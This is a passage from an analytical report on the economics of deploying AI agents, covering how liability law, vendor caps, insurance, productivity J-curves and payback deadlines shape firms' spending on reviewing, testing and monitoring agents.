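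Air Canada paid more than Moffatt's full loss for this one error, but its share of the losses from all such errors would depend on how many customers claim. Moffatt waited about fifteen months for the decision, and most people would probably not pursue C$650 for that long. If a third of wronged customers pursued their claims and won on similar terms, the airline would pay about 42% of the total damage, roughly the share at which review becomes profitable in the example.

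The legal standard also matters, because a negligence rule can strongly encourage review. Moffatt won because the airline had been negligent, and a firm that takes reasonable care can escape this kind of claim. Suppose a court would accept review as reasonable care and would otherwise make the firm pay in full. The firm in the example would then earn $6.50 per task with review and $2.50 without it, and customers would bear the cost of the errors that reviewers miss. But this works only if firms know what courts will accept, and it is still unclear what reasonable care means for a firm that uses agents.

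### Caps in vendor contracts

A firm that compensates a customer may try to recover the money from the vendor that sold it the agent. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe, often at the fees the firm paid over the previous year. In the example, a firm that handles 12,000 tasks a year would pay at most $6,000 in fees, while an unreviewed agent would do $72,000 of damage. Under such a cap, the vendor would pay no more than a twelfth of the damage, even if it accepted the blame for every error.

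A cap like this gives the deploying firm more reason to check the agent, because the firm cannot recover losses above the cap from the vendor. It also gives the vendor less reason to prevent errors, so it affects how vendors and customers divide the work of making agents safe.

The deploying firm can try the same approach with its own customers, for example by stating in its terms that they should not rely on the agent. If courts enforce such terms, the firm bears a smaller share of the losses, and review may cost it more than it saves. The firm might still pay for review if the terms drove customers away, but few customers read them.

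### What the EU's new product law covers

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and prevents companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person under its rules. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

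However, the directive covers little of the damage that office agents usually do. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for those purposes. A company whose database an agent deletes therefore can't claim under the directive, and neither could a passenger in Moffatt's position, who paid too much for a flight but suffered no injury and lost no property or data. Both would have to rely on other national law, such as contract or negligence law.

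The directive also doesn't usually apply to a firm that simply buys an agent and uses it. It applies mainly to the manufacturer, usually the agent's vendor, and to the model's developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. A deploying firm counts as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, and may count as one if it puts its own name on a bought agent or substantially modifies it. The directive therefore leaves the loss share about the same for most deploying firms.

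Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that may matter a good deal for agents. A developer might use it to argue that nobody could have predicted a particular failure. The standard is what anyone could have discovered, so a company that skipped an ordinary test could not plead ignorance of what the test would have found. The company also stays responsible for harmful updates, and for failing to provide safety updates, while the software remains under its control.

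The rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a May 2026 correction moved forward from 9 December. Directives generally bind private companies only through national laws, and many countries were running late. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), reported around August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

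National laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have drafted wording that could make it easier for claimants to win a presumption in their favour, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. A vendor could therefore be liable for a failure in Finland but not for the same failure in Germany.

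A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to help people bring fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. Recent incidents with agents have revived the argument for such a law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build, sell and use AI.

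### American proposals to make developers pay

In the United States, two proposals would shift more of the damage to developers, but neither is law. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The CLAIM Act, sponsored by Democratic member of Congress Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

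The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have put more emphasis on penalties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) highlights civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and states' freedom to pass stronger laws. Penalties can apply to a company that breaks the rules even if nobody has been harmed yet, so they may deter failures that victims would never notice or could never trace to a particular model.

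Making developers liable would not necessarily make deploying firms more careful. If an injured person collects from the developer, the deploying firm may pay less and have less reason to check its agent. The developer could charge more to customers who don't review the agent's work, or require review in its contracts. Either way, the developer would need to find out whether its customers review the work.

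### When insurance makes firms more careful

Insurance moves losses from the firm to an insurer, which can make the firm less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose the firm in the example would otherwise bear the whole loss, but buys a policy that covers all of it for a fixed premium. Review still costs $2 per task but no longer saves the firm anything, so the firm stops reviewing.

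The insurer can prevent this if it can see what the firm does. A premium that covers the expected losses would be $6 per task without review and $1.20 with it, so paying $2 for review would cut the firm's premium by $4.80. Alternatively, the insurer could make the firm pay the first part of every loss. In the example, review becomes profitable again once that part exceeds $25 per error. Insurers can also inspect their clients, refuse to cover careless ones and reject claims from firms that break the policy's conditions.

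Trout argues that these efforts can outweigh the harm from moral hazard, and so make insurance better than liability alone, only where something has already distorted the firm's incentives, such as an inability to pay. In the example where errors come all at once, the firm with $200,000 would expect to pay $2 per task in compensation and would earn $6.50 without review. If it had to insure against the whole loss at a premium that reflected its precautions, it would choose review and earn $5.30, and total damage would fall sharply.

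But this firm would not buy the policy voluntarily, because it would lose $1.20 per task by doing so. Trout therefore argues that governments have to make insurance compulsory for firms that could not pay for the harm they might do. Trout cites some evidence for this from research on environmental damage, which found that firms take less care when bankruptcy limits their losses, and that compulsory insurance can improve the results.

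Insurers may also help with rare disasters, which people tend to underestimate. An insurer that could face one enormous claim cannot wait for years of data before setting prices, so it has good reason to inspect clients in advance. Nuclear insurers, for example, inspect power plants. Car insurers tested how well vehicles protect people in crashes long before the US road safety regulator did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. A group of insurers could pay for that research more easily than competing carmakers, because insurers would benefit from safer cars whichever company sold them.

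In other cases, insurers reduce lawsuits more than harm. Trout cites research finding that employers' insurers mainly taught firms how to avoid discrimination claims, not how to treat staff better, and that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Clear, strict liability makes these tactics less useful, because a firm can't escape payment by hiding how careless it was. Insurers also put much more effort into reducing losses for large commercial clients than for small businesses, where an inspection may cost more than it saves.

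These conditions suggest that insurance will do little about the everyday errors of office agents, which are mostly small and frequent and fall on customers. Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophic harm to third parties, and proposes compulsory cover for a few major AI developers, preferably through an insurer they jointly own. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, which did not fund the research. The argument rests mainly on economic theory and examples from other industries. Trout also argues that insurers will often fail to reduce harm, a less favourable view of them than one might expect.

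When the law sets a firm's loss share low, even a perfectly informed insurer cannot correct it. If the firm in the example is legally responsible for only a quarter of the damage, the insurer's expected losses are $1.50 per task without review and $0.30 with it. The insurer would offer a discount of at most $1.20 for review that costs $2, so the firm would skip the review. The other three quarters of the damage would affect neither the premium nor the firm's decision.

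Some insurers now exclude AI from general business policies, while others have begun to sell policies designed for it. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and technology policies for exclusions before the EU rules take effect. A firm is responsible for any loss its policy excludes, so a firm that can pay has a good reason to supervise its agent. A firm that hasn't noticed the exclusion will behave as though it were insured, and if it can't pay, its customers bear the loss.

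## The delay between spending on AI and seeing returns

An agent that will eventually pay for itself may lose money at first, because staff have to learn to work with it and managers have to redesign procedures around it while keeping up with ordinary work. A manager who has not yet seen returns may fully deploy the agent before it is ready. The delay can also be a good reason for patience, or an excuse for continuing a project that will never pay off. Economists have argued about such delays since the 1980s, when computers seemed to add very little to productivity.

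### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American computing capacity grew about a hundredfold in the 1970s and 1980s, yet labour productivity growth slowed from over 3% a year in the 1960s to roughly 1% in the 1980s. This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox.

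In a 1993 article, Erik Brynjolfsson set out four possible explanations for why spending on computers had not shown up as higher productivity. One was mismeasurement, since statisticians could mistake the higher price of a better product for inflation. Another was a lag, since surveys and statistical studies suggested that computers took two to five years to affect a firm's results. A third was redistribution, in which computers helped firms take business from each other, for instance through better market research, without raising the industry's total output. The last was mismanagement. Managers may have bought computers that were not worth the money, partly because the benefits were so hard to measure.

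These explanations lead to different decisions. A manager who thinks the returns are delayed should wait for them, while one who suspects mismanagement should stop spending. If AI only redistributes profits among firms, the decision is less clear, because a firm can profit from a technology that doesn't benefit its industry as a whole.

American productivity growth recovered in the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson and others found that firms that invested in computers were more productive, at least when they also changed how they worked. Many economists took this as evidence that returns lag behind investment. However, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues reported in 2014 little evidence of faster productivity growth in computer-intensive manufacturing after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did grow quickly, it was because employment fell even faster than output. And even if the lag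 explains the average return, many early computer projects failed.

### How the J-curve works

In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a theory of this lag, which they called the productivity J-curve. A firm's accountants record the purchase of a machine as an investment, but when the firm pays staff to redesign a procedure or learn a new system, the accountants usually record only a cost, although the firm may benefit for years.

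Productivity compares what a firm produces with what it uses. At first, some staff spend their time redesigning work, which nobody counts as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, the redesigned work yields extra output, but nobody counts the redesign among the firm's inputs, so measured productivity rises by more than it should.

Suppose ten workers each produce $100,000 of output a year. In the first year, two of them stop their ordinary work to redesign the firm's procedures around an agent, and the redesign is worth the $200,000 of output they give up. From the second year, the ten workers together produce $1,100,000 a year. The redesign also costs $50,000 a year, because it gradually goes out of date and ties up money the firm could have used elsewhere.

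| | Before | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted output | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Uncounted value of the new redesign | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Uncounted yearly cost of the redesign | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 |
| Output per worker, counting the redesign | $100,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% and then settles 10% above its starting point. With the redesign included, productivity never falls and eventually rises by 5%.

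The firm has $200,000 less to sell in the first year and recovers that amount only at the end of the third year, so a firm that required payback within two years would reject the project.

A firm can also lose output because a new system disrupts work that used to go smoothly. This loss creates nothing of value, and it would remain even with better accounting.

### Early losses in American factories

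*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a J-curve in individual businesses, using US Census Bureau data on manufacturing from 2017 and 2021. The study covered industrial AI, such as machine vision, AI-enabled robots and software that predicts sales or schedules maintenance. The surveys predate ChatGPT and do not cover language-model agents.

The main survey was compulsory and covered about 28,500 plants in 2021. About 23% of American plants used any AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, a typical difference between plants. Their main outcome was total factor productivity, which compares a plant's output with its combined labour and capital.

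Plants with one standard deviation more AI were 1.33% less productive than plants with similar size, equipment, management and other characteristics. A comparison of each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017, using a separate dataset of about 55,000 firms, found a loss of about 2%.

A third method gave a far larger loss of 44%. Well-run plants may adopt AI sooner, which could hide some of the damage, so the researchers used a survey question about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding the plant back. Plants that did not report this problem used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and produced about 6% less per worker. The method attributes such gaps entirely to the extra AI and scales them up about twelvefold, to match a full standard deviation of AI use.

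Any other productivity difference between the two groups would also be multiplied by twelve. The researchers checked for such a difference in custom workshops and single-plant firms, where expertise had no clear effect on AI use. They found no clear productivity gap there, which is reassuring. But the 44% applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on having the expertise. These were about 3% of the sample, and few were highly digitised. The losses of 1% to 2% are probably a better guide to an ordinary plant, though they may be somewhat too low.

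Plants at least 25 years old lost the most, and younger ones showed no clear loss. Firms trying to enter new markets lost less than others, as did plants that made a few products in a continuous flow. AI use also led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. These changes suggest that much of the dip was real disruption and not only an accounting error.

Older plants also gave up some established management practices as they adopted AI. Ordinary employees reviewed performance figures less often and were less aware of production targets. McElheran and colleagues think the plants lost knowledge that front-line workers used to supply as a result.

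### How the estimates changed between versions

In April 2025, McElheran and colleagues put the largest loss at over 60 percentage points, a figure that MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeated. The December 2025 version of their paper gives 44%. Both figures come from the same estimate, a change of −0.587 on a logarithmic scale, and 44% is the correct conversion: $e^{-0.587} - 1 = -0.44$.

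The share of older plants' losses that comes from abandoned management practices also changed, from about a third in the April version to about half in the December version. The April figure seems better. On the logarithmic scale, the practices account for 0.39 of a total loss of 1.13, which is about a third. The December version converts both numbers to percentage losses, 32% and 68%, before dividing, but percentage losses can't be added like logarithmic ones. The same conversion would give all other causes a loss of 52%, which brings the sum to 84% instead of 68%.

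The December version is also more cautious about causes. In the April abstract, the researchers reported "causal evidence" of a J-curve. In December, they wrote that they were not trying to derive definitive causal estimates from the expertise question, although their conclusion still describes AI as causing the early losses.

### Whether the factories recovered

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. Younger firms gained more than older ones.

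This is consistent with the rising part of a J-curve, but 0.3% is small compared with an earlier loss of about 2%. The comparison is rough because the two figures are based on slightly different measures of productivity. Still, the average adopter had probably not made up its lost productivity by 2021. McElheran and colleagues do not know exactly when each firm adopted AI and can't determine when the returns turn positive.

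The growth figures also leave out firms that did not survive until 2021. If AI projects helped cause some of those failures, the average is too favourable.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covers the more recent period, since language models spread through offices. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

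The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. They expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people.

A J-curve should begin with a loss, but most of these executives reported no change. Light use is a simpler explanation. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a firm that has barely changed its work should expect little early loss or later gain. Many firms were still in this position in November 2026, when executives told Peck (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026) that most companies had not worked out what to do after giving employees access to AI tools.

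Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found somewhat more positive results. They surveyed 734 financial executives, mostly in late 2025, and asked how much AI had changed their firms' results. The executives thought AI had raised output per worker by about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied a gain of only about 0.6%.

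Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delayed revenue and quality improvements that sales figures do not yet capture. Executives may also overestimate what AI has done for them. A later survey could help separate these explanations, because revenue should catch up if the problem is delay.

Most firms in the same survey were investing little in AI. Half of the small firms expected to spend $12,500 or less on it in 2026, and half of the large ones $300,000 or less. Most of this spending was for subscriptions, services and training, which makes it cheap to stop. Earlier waves of computing greatly increased the equipment and other capital per worker (capital deepening), but the typical firm in this survey showed very little increase.

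A subscription lets a firm use a model that someone else paid to build, but the firm still has to redesign its own refund procedure and teach its clerks which of the agent's answers to distrust. If firms are skipping that work, they can't cite the J-curve as a reason to expect a large gain later.

The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that cumulative US productivity growth since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 was 1.9% higher than expected. Some of the extra growth may be unrelated to AI.

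### J-curves in company accounts

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the annual filings of large American companies from 2016 to 2025, on a scale from 1 (no sign of AI adoption) to 5 (AI is central to the business). By 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4.

Yu and colleagues found that profit margins followed a J-curve as AI adoption scores rose, but they found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee. The curve runs from low to high adoption, but a firm waiting for returns needs to know what happens over time. A company with a middling score and poor margins may never become a heavy user with good margins. Profitable companies may also find it easier to adopt AI deeply, and Yu and colleagues make no claim about causes.

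*The Innovation Tax* (2026) follows American banks over time. Their return on assets slipped relative to similar banks in the quarters before they first mentioned generative AI in official filings, then jumped by 0.4 percentage points in the quarter of the first mention. The study interprets this as a J-curve, with banks paying for preparations before adoption. But a redesigned process is unlikely to raise returns in the same quarter it is announced. Banks may instead prefer to announce AI projects when business is going well.

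### More code than finished software

Software shows in more detail what happens between an agent's output and a firm's revenue. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier.

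With autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a person types, developers recorded 40% more changes to their code. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But with all three kinds of tool, developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

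Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, much of it human review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. If AI multiplies the supply of code by $A$ and people's effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

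$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which 1% more code initially raises the next stage's output. At an illustrative $\theta$ of 0.5, doubling the code raises that output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Some limit applies at any $\theta$ below 1.

A bottleneck like this lasts until the firm hires more reviewers, finds a quicker way to review, or reviews less. Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should look at where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can help there.

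Delay may still explain some of the remaining shortfall. Across four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data fit either explanation. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where many business agents work.

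### How a missing return can lead to early deployment

One source of pressure is that a small pilot may save too little to show up in a department's accounts. Suppose an agent cuts the cost of handling an invoice by 20%, and a pilot gives it 5% of a department's invoices. The department's total invoice-handling costs fall by 1%, which ordinary monthly variation could easily hide. A manager who has to show a saving in the accounts must give the agent many more invoices, whether or not it is ready for them.

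Large firms have been expanding their use of agents. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Pressure to justify earlier spending could explain the rise, but so could better agents or large firms' ability to spread the cost of redesign over more work.

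Some firms also act on expected productivity gains before seeing them. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity, and that some firms are cutting jobs anyway. A firm that lays off staff because it expects an agent to succeed has fewer people to check the agent's work and will find it harder to return to the old process.

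Another risk is that managers shorten the dip by cutting the work that causes it. In the example with ten workers, suppose one of the two people on the redesign was building tests for the agent. Sending that person back to ordinary work would add $100,000 to the first year's counted output. The damage from worse testing would show up later, and perhaps in another department's budget.

This saving could be self-defeating. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI-assisted software development is at the bottom of its J-curve because firms adopted the tools before they had good specifications, verification and governance. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but if it is correct, firms that cut verification to escape the dip will stay in it longer.

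Code review is especially vulnerable to cuts. When people can't check code as fast as agents write it, a firm can immediately release more by checking less.

The closest evidence of a link between the dip and weaker oversight comes from the older factories that McElheran and colleagues studied, but there the weaker oversight seems to have come first. AI use led plants to drop monitoring practices, which seems to have lowered productivity. The study did not measure spending on safety or test whether disappointing results led managers to cut it. A direct test would compare firms' testing and monitoring budgets before and after their AI projects fell short of expectations.

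Slow returns can also make firms more careful. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, firms that had not invested in AI gave immature technology as one of the main reasons. A firm that expects a dip can set money aside for it and keep the agent in a pilot while staff finish the redesign.

### Telling a temporary dip from a failure

Two AI projects can lose the same amount of money and have very different prospects. Suppose each costs a firm $20,000 a month and saves it $10,000. The first firm spends the $20,000 on redesign and training that will end after a year, while the second spends it on correcting the agent's mistakes. Both managers can describe the $10,000 monthly loss as the bottom of a J-curve.

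After a year, the first firm begins to gain $10,000 a month and recovers its losses by the end of the second year. The second firm keeps losing money unless the agent improves. If the cost of corrections is proportional to the number of errors, the agent has to make half as many errors for the firm to break even. To tell these projects apart, a firm needs to record set-up costs separately from the cost of checking and repair, and to track the cost of each correct result over time. Counting the tasks each agent completes would not distinguish them, because the second agent may complete as many as the first.

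A comparison group would make the evidence stronger. A firm with twenty offices could introduce the agent in ten of them, chosen at random, and in the others six months later. Without that comparison, it might credit the agent with a fall in costs that came from a quiet season. The firm should also include offices that abandon the agent in its results, or it will repeat the problem with the surviving factories.

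Measuring returns only in the department that uses an agent can understate or overstate them. McElheran and colleagues estimated that when one plant adopted AI, other plants in the same firm became more productive. An agent can also shift costs to other departments, for example if it closes complaints quickly and customers then call another team.

Managers should write down in advance how deep they expect the dip to be and when it should end. Otherwise they can keep moving the date, and no result will count against the project. New models make it harder to keep to such a forecast, because a firm may replace its agent long before the two to five years that computers seemed to take to pay off. A better model can rescue a struggling project, but it can also make an expensive redesign obsolete before the redesign pays for itself.

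## How payback deadlines affect testing and monitoring

Many firms set a payback cutoff, the longest time a project may take to recover its cost, and reject any project that would take longer, however much it would earn later. This discourages spending on testing and monitoring, because the firm pays for them early but the losses they prevent are spread over the whole time the agent is in use.

### A good investment that misses the cutoff

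Suppose a monitoring system costs $300,000 and cuts the expected losses from an agent's errors by $200,000 a year. It pays back in 18 months, so a firm that requires payback within 12 months would reject it. Yet over five years, at a discount rate of 10%, the savings are worth about $758,000 today, which gives the system a net present value of about $458,000.

For a five-year project with equal yearly benefits, a one-year payback cutoff is equivalent to requiring a return of about 97% a year, and a two-year cutoff about 41%. The monitoring system returns about 60%. The cutoff is stricter for longer projects because benefits after the deadline don't count. A two-year project needs a return of only 62% to pay back in one year.

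Firms have sensible reasons for setting a cutoff. Forecasts of distant benefits are often too optimistic, a firm short of cash may not be able to wait, and agents go out of date quickly. But the monitoring system would have a net present value of about $47,000 even if the firm scrapped it after two years.

These figures assume that the firm bears all the damage from the agent's errors. If it bore only half, the system would take three years to pay for itself and would fail even a two-year cutoff, although its net present value over five years would still be about $79,000.

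Whether monitoring meets a payback deadline also depends on whether the firm judges it separately or as part of the agent. Suppose the agent costs $1.2 million and earns $100,000 a month, so it pays back twelve months after launch. With monitoring, the project costs $1.5 million, earns about $117,000 a month and pays back in just under 13 months. A firm with a 15-month cutoff would accept the combined project but reject monitoring if it were proposed separately after launch, because the extra $300,000 would take about 18 months to recover. However, the agent alone pays back slightly faster than the combined project, so a manager competing for funds has a reason to leave monitoring out of the original proposal.

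### Losses that may come too late to count

The $200,000 a year could be an average of many small losses or a few very large ones. Suppose the system prevents one kind of accident that would cost $4 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one accident during a manager's three-year tenure is only 14% ($1 - 0.95^3$). In the other 86% of cases, a manager who buys the system leaves with $300,000 in extra costs and no visible benefit, while a manager who doesn't buy it appears to have saved money.

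The system would still prevent an average of $600,000 in losses over those three years, twice its cost. A manager who cared only about the firm's average result would buy it. But firms usually judge managers by what actually happened, and the harshest penalty they can impose after an accident is roughly the same whether the accident cost $4 million or $40 million. In this respect, the manager is much like a firm that can't pay for all the damage it does.

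A firm can reduce this problem by recording the errors that monitoring catches, including minor ones. An agent that could cause a $4 million accident probably makes smaller mistakes of the same kind more often. A manager who can show that monitoring stopped thirty of them has some evidence of its value, even if the large accident never happens.

### Testing against the clock

A payback deadline limits testing most directly when it is counted from the first spending. Suppose the $1.2 million agent must pay back its cost within 18 months of the project's start. If it returns $100,000 a month, it needs 12 months of operation to do so, which leaves six months for building and testing. If building takes four months, two remain for testing. Because testing is the last stage before launch, a two-month delay in building would leave no time for it. A dip in productivity after launch, as in the J-curve,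 would also reduce the time available for testing.

More testing may be worthwhile even if it makes the firm miss its payback deadline. Suppose three extra months of testing would remove enough errors to raise earnings from $100,000 to $120,000 a month, leaving aside the cost of the tests. The firm would launch after nine months and recover its money ten months later, one month past its 18-month deadline. By the end of the second year, the better-tested agent would have earned as much as the one launched earlier. After five years it would have earned $720,000 more, before discounting. To meet the deadline, the extra testing would have to raise monthly earnings by a third, to about $133,000.

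The firm could instead measure the payback period from launch. Time spent on testing would no longer count against the project, but its cost still would. The firm would need some other limit on development, because a weak project that never launched would never face the deadline.

### How much to spend on preventing losses

A payback cutoff sets the date by which protection must pay for itself, but it doesn't determine how much protection a firm should buy. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) proposes a model for choosing that amount in computer security. With some care, the model can also be applied to testing an agent.

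In the model, $v$ is the probability that an attack will succeed if the firm spends nothing more on security. $L$ is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one, so the expected loss is $vL$. If the firm spends $z$, the probability of success falls to $S(z,v)$, and the firm's expected net benefit is

$$[v - S(z,v)]L - z$$

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

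Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm cares only about average results, over a single period, and that no loss is catastrophic. They also assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, that no amount of spending removes it completely, and that there are no fixed costs, so even the first dollar helps. For two broad families of the function $S$, they proved that the best amount to spend is never more than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

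In one of these families, every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the first dollar reduces the expected loss by $x$ dollars, the best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, is

$$\frac{\ln x}{x}$$

This share is highest when $x = e$ (about 2.72), where it equals $1/e$. If $x$ is 1 or less, the protection is too weak to be worth buying. If $x$ is very large, a small amount of spending removes most of the risk.

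Suppose an agent's errors will cost an expected $400,000, and every $100,000 of testing halves the remaining loss. The first $100,000 saves $200,000, the second saves $100,000, and the third saves only $50,000. The best amount to spend is about $147,000, close to the 37% limit. If every $10,000 halved the loss, the firm should spend only about $48,000, or 12%, so the 37% limit is a maximum rather than a recommended budget.

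The best amount to spend on testing depends on how many years of losses the firm counts, even though the model has no deadlines. Suppose the $400,000 is the expected loss in each of the next five years, and testing before launch reduces all of them equally. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of those losses is about $1.5 million, and the best amount to spend on testing rises to about $339,000. A manager who counts only the first year's losses would spend less than half of that.

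In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that the best amount to spend can exceed the 37% ceiling. It can reach almost 50% of the expected loss under the original assumptions, and close to 100% if one technical condition, on how smoothly the risk falls, is relaxed. The ceiling fails when a particular sum removes nearly all of the risk and a smaller sum would leave much of it. For example, paying $90,000 to prevent an expected loss of $100,000 is worthwhile if nothing cheaper would work. Some of the best protections for agents work this way, such as keeping backups where the agent can't reach them.

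Two later studies support higher spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension of the model that adds the losses a breach causes to other people, which raises the amount worth spending from society's point of view. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes attackers who choose their own actions, and finds that a defender should generally spend substantially more than the original model implies. That result matters much more for an agent that criminals may try to trick into making payments than for one that misreads invoices.

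A firm cannot use any of these models to predict how quickly testing will reduce its own agent's errors. Willemson points out that there is no reason to expect real risks to follow either of the original families. A firm can estimate the rate by recording how many serious faults it finds in each week of its own testing. If it is still finding as many in the eighth week as in the first, diminishing returns have not yet set in.

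### Managers who give up value to meet a target

Managers at listed companies also face quarterly earnings targets, and may cut useful spending to meet them. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at public companies, and interviewed 20 more. If earnings seemed likely to fall short near the end of a quarter, about 80% agreed that their companies would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% that they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Among executives at technology companies, the figures were 90% and 72%.

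Another question described a project with a 16% return at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still exactly meet analysts' forecasts, but at 59% if the project would make it miss by ten cents a share. Separately, 78% said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

Many of the executives thought this was reasonable, because investors could react severely to a small miss. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one cent. Executives also worried about their careers, and one told Graham and colleagues that missing the target would mean losing the job.

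The survey has clear limits. Only about one in ten of the executives approached responded, and their answers were about hypothetical choices. It also took place soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting costs than to adjusting the accounts. But people seldom exaggerate how much value they would destroy, so the true figures could be higher.

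Workplace injury records are evidence of what firms actually do. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found higher rates of injury and illness at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports rates of about one worker in 24 compared with one in 27. With other factors controlled for, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast. Caskey and Ozel linked the difference to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

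Digital security seems to suffer in a similar way. Singapore Management University describes research that linked unusual cuts in discretionary spending at American companies to a higher risk of data breaches, mainly at firms that seemed to be cutting to meet short-term earnings targets. Some firms appeared to become less short-sighted after breaches at others in their industry. Neither this research nor the study of injuries covered AI agents or randomly assigned cuts to firms. But testing and monitoring are also discretionary, and a firm can postpone them without immediately losing sales.

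Tong and Zhang's *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* (2024) found that markets penalised companies that cut research and development to meet short-term earnings goals, especially companies with more sophisticated investors. Investors are probably less likely to penalise cuts to the testing and monitoring of AI agents, because these cuts are harder to see. Many companies report research spending separately in their accounts, but investors rarely learn how long a company tested an agent or how many people check its work.

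### What firms expect from AI projects

Firms often say they want AI projects to pay back quickly, but they don't always stop the ones that take longer. Deloitte surveyed 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East in August and September 2025 for *AI ROI*. Most said a typical use of AI took two to four years to produce a satisfactory return, and only 6% reported payback in under a year. By comparison, Deloitte says firms expect technology investments to pay back in seven to twelve months.

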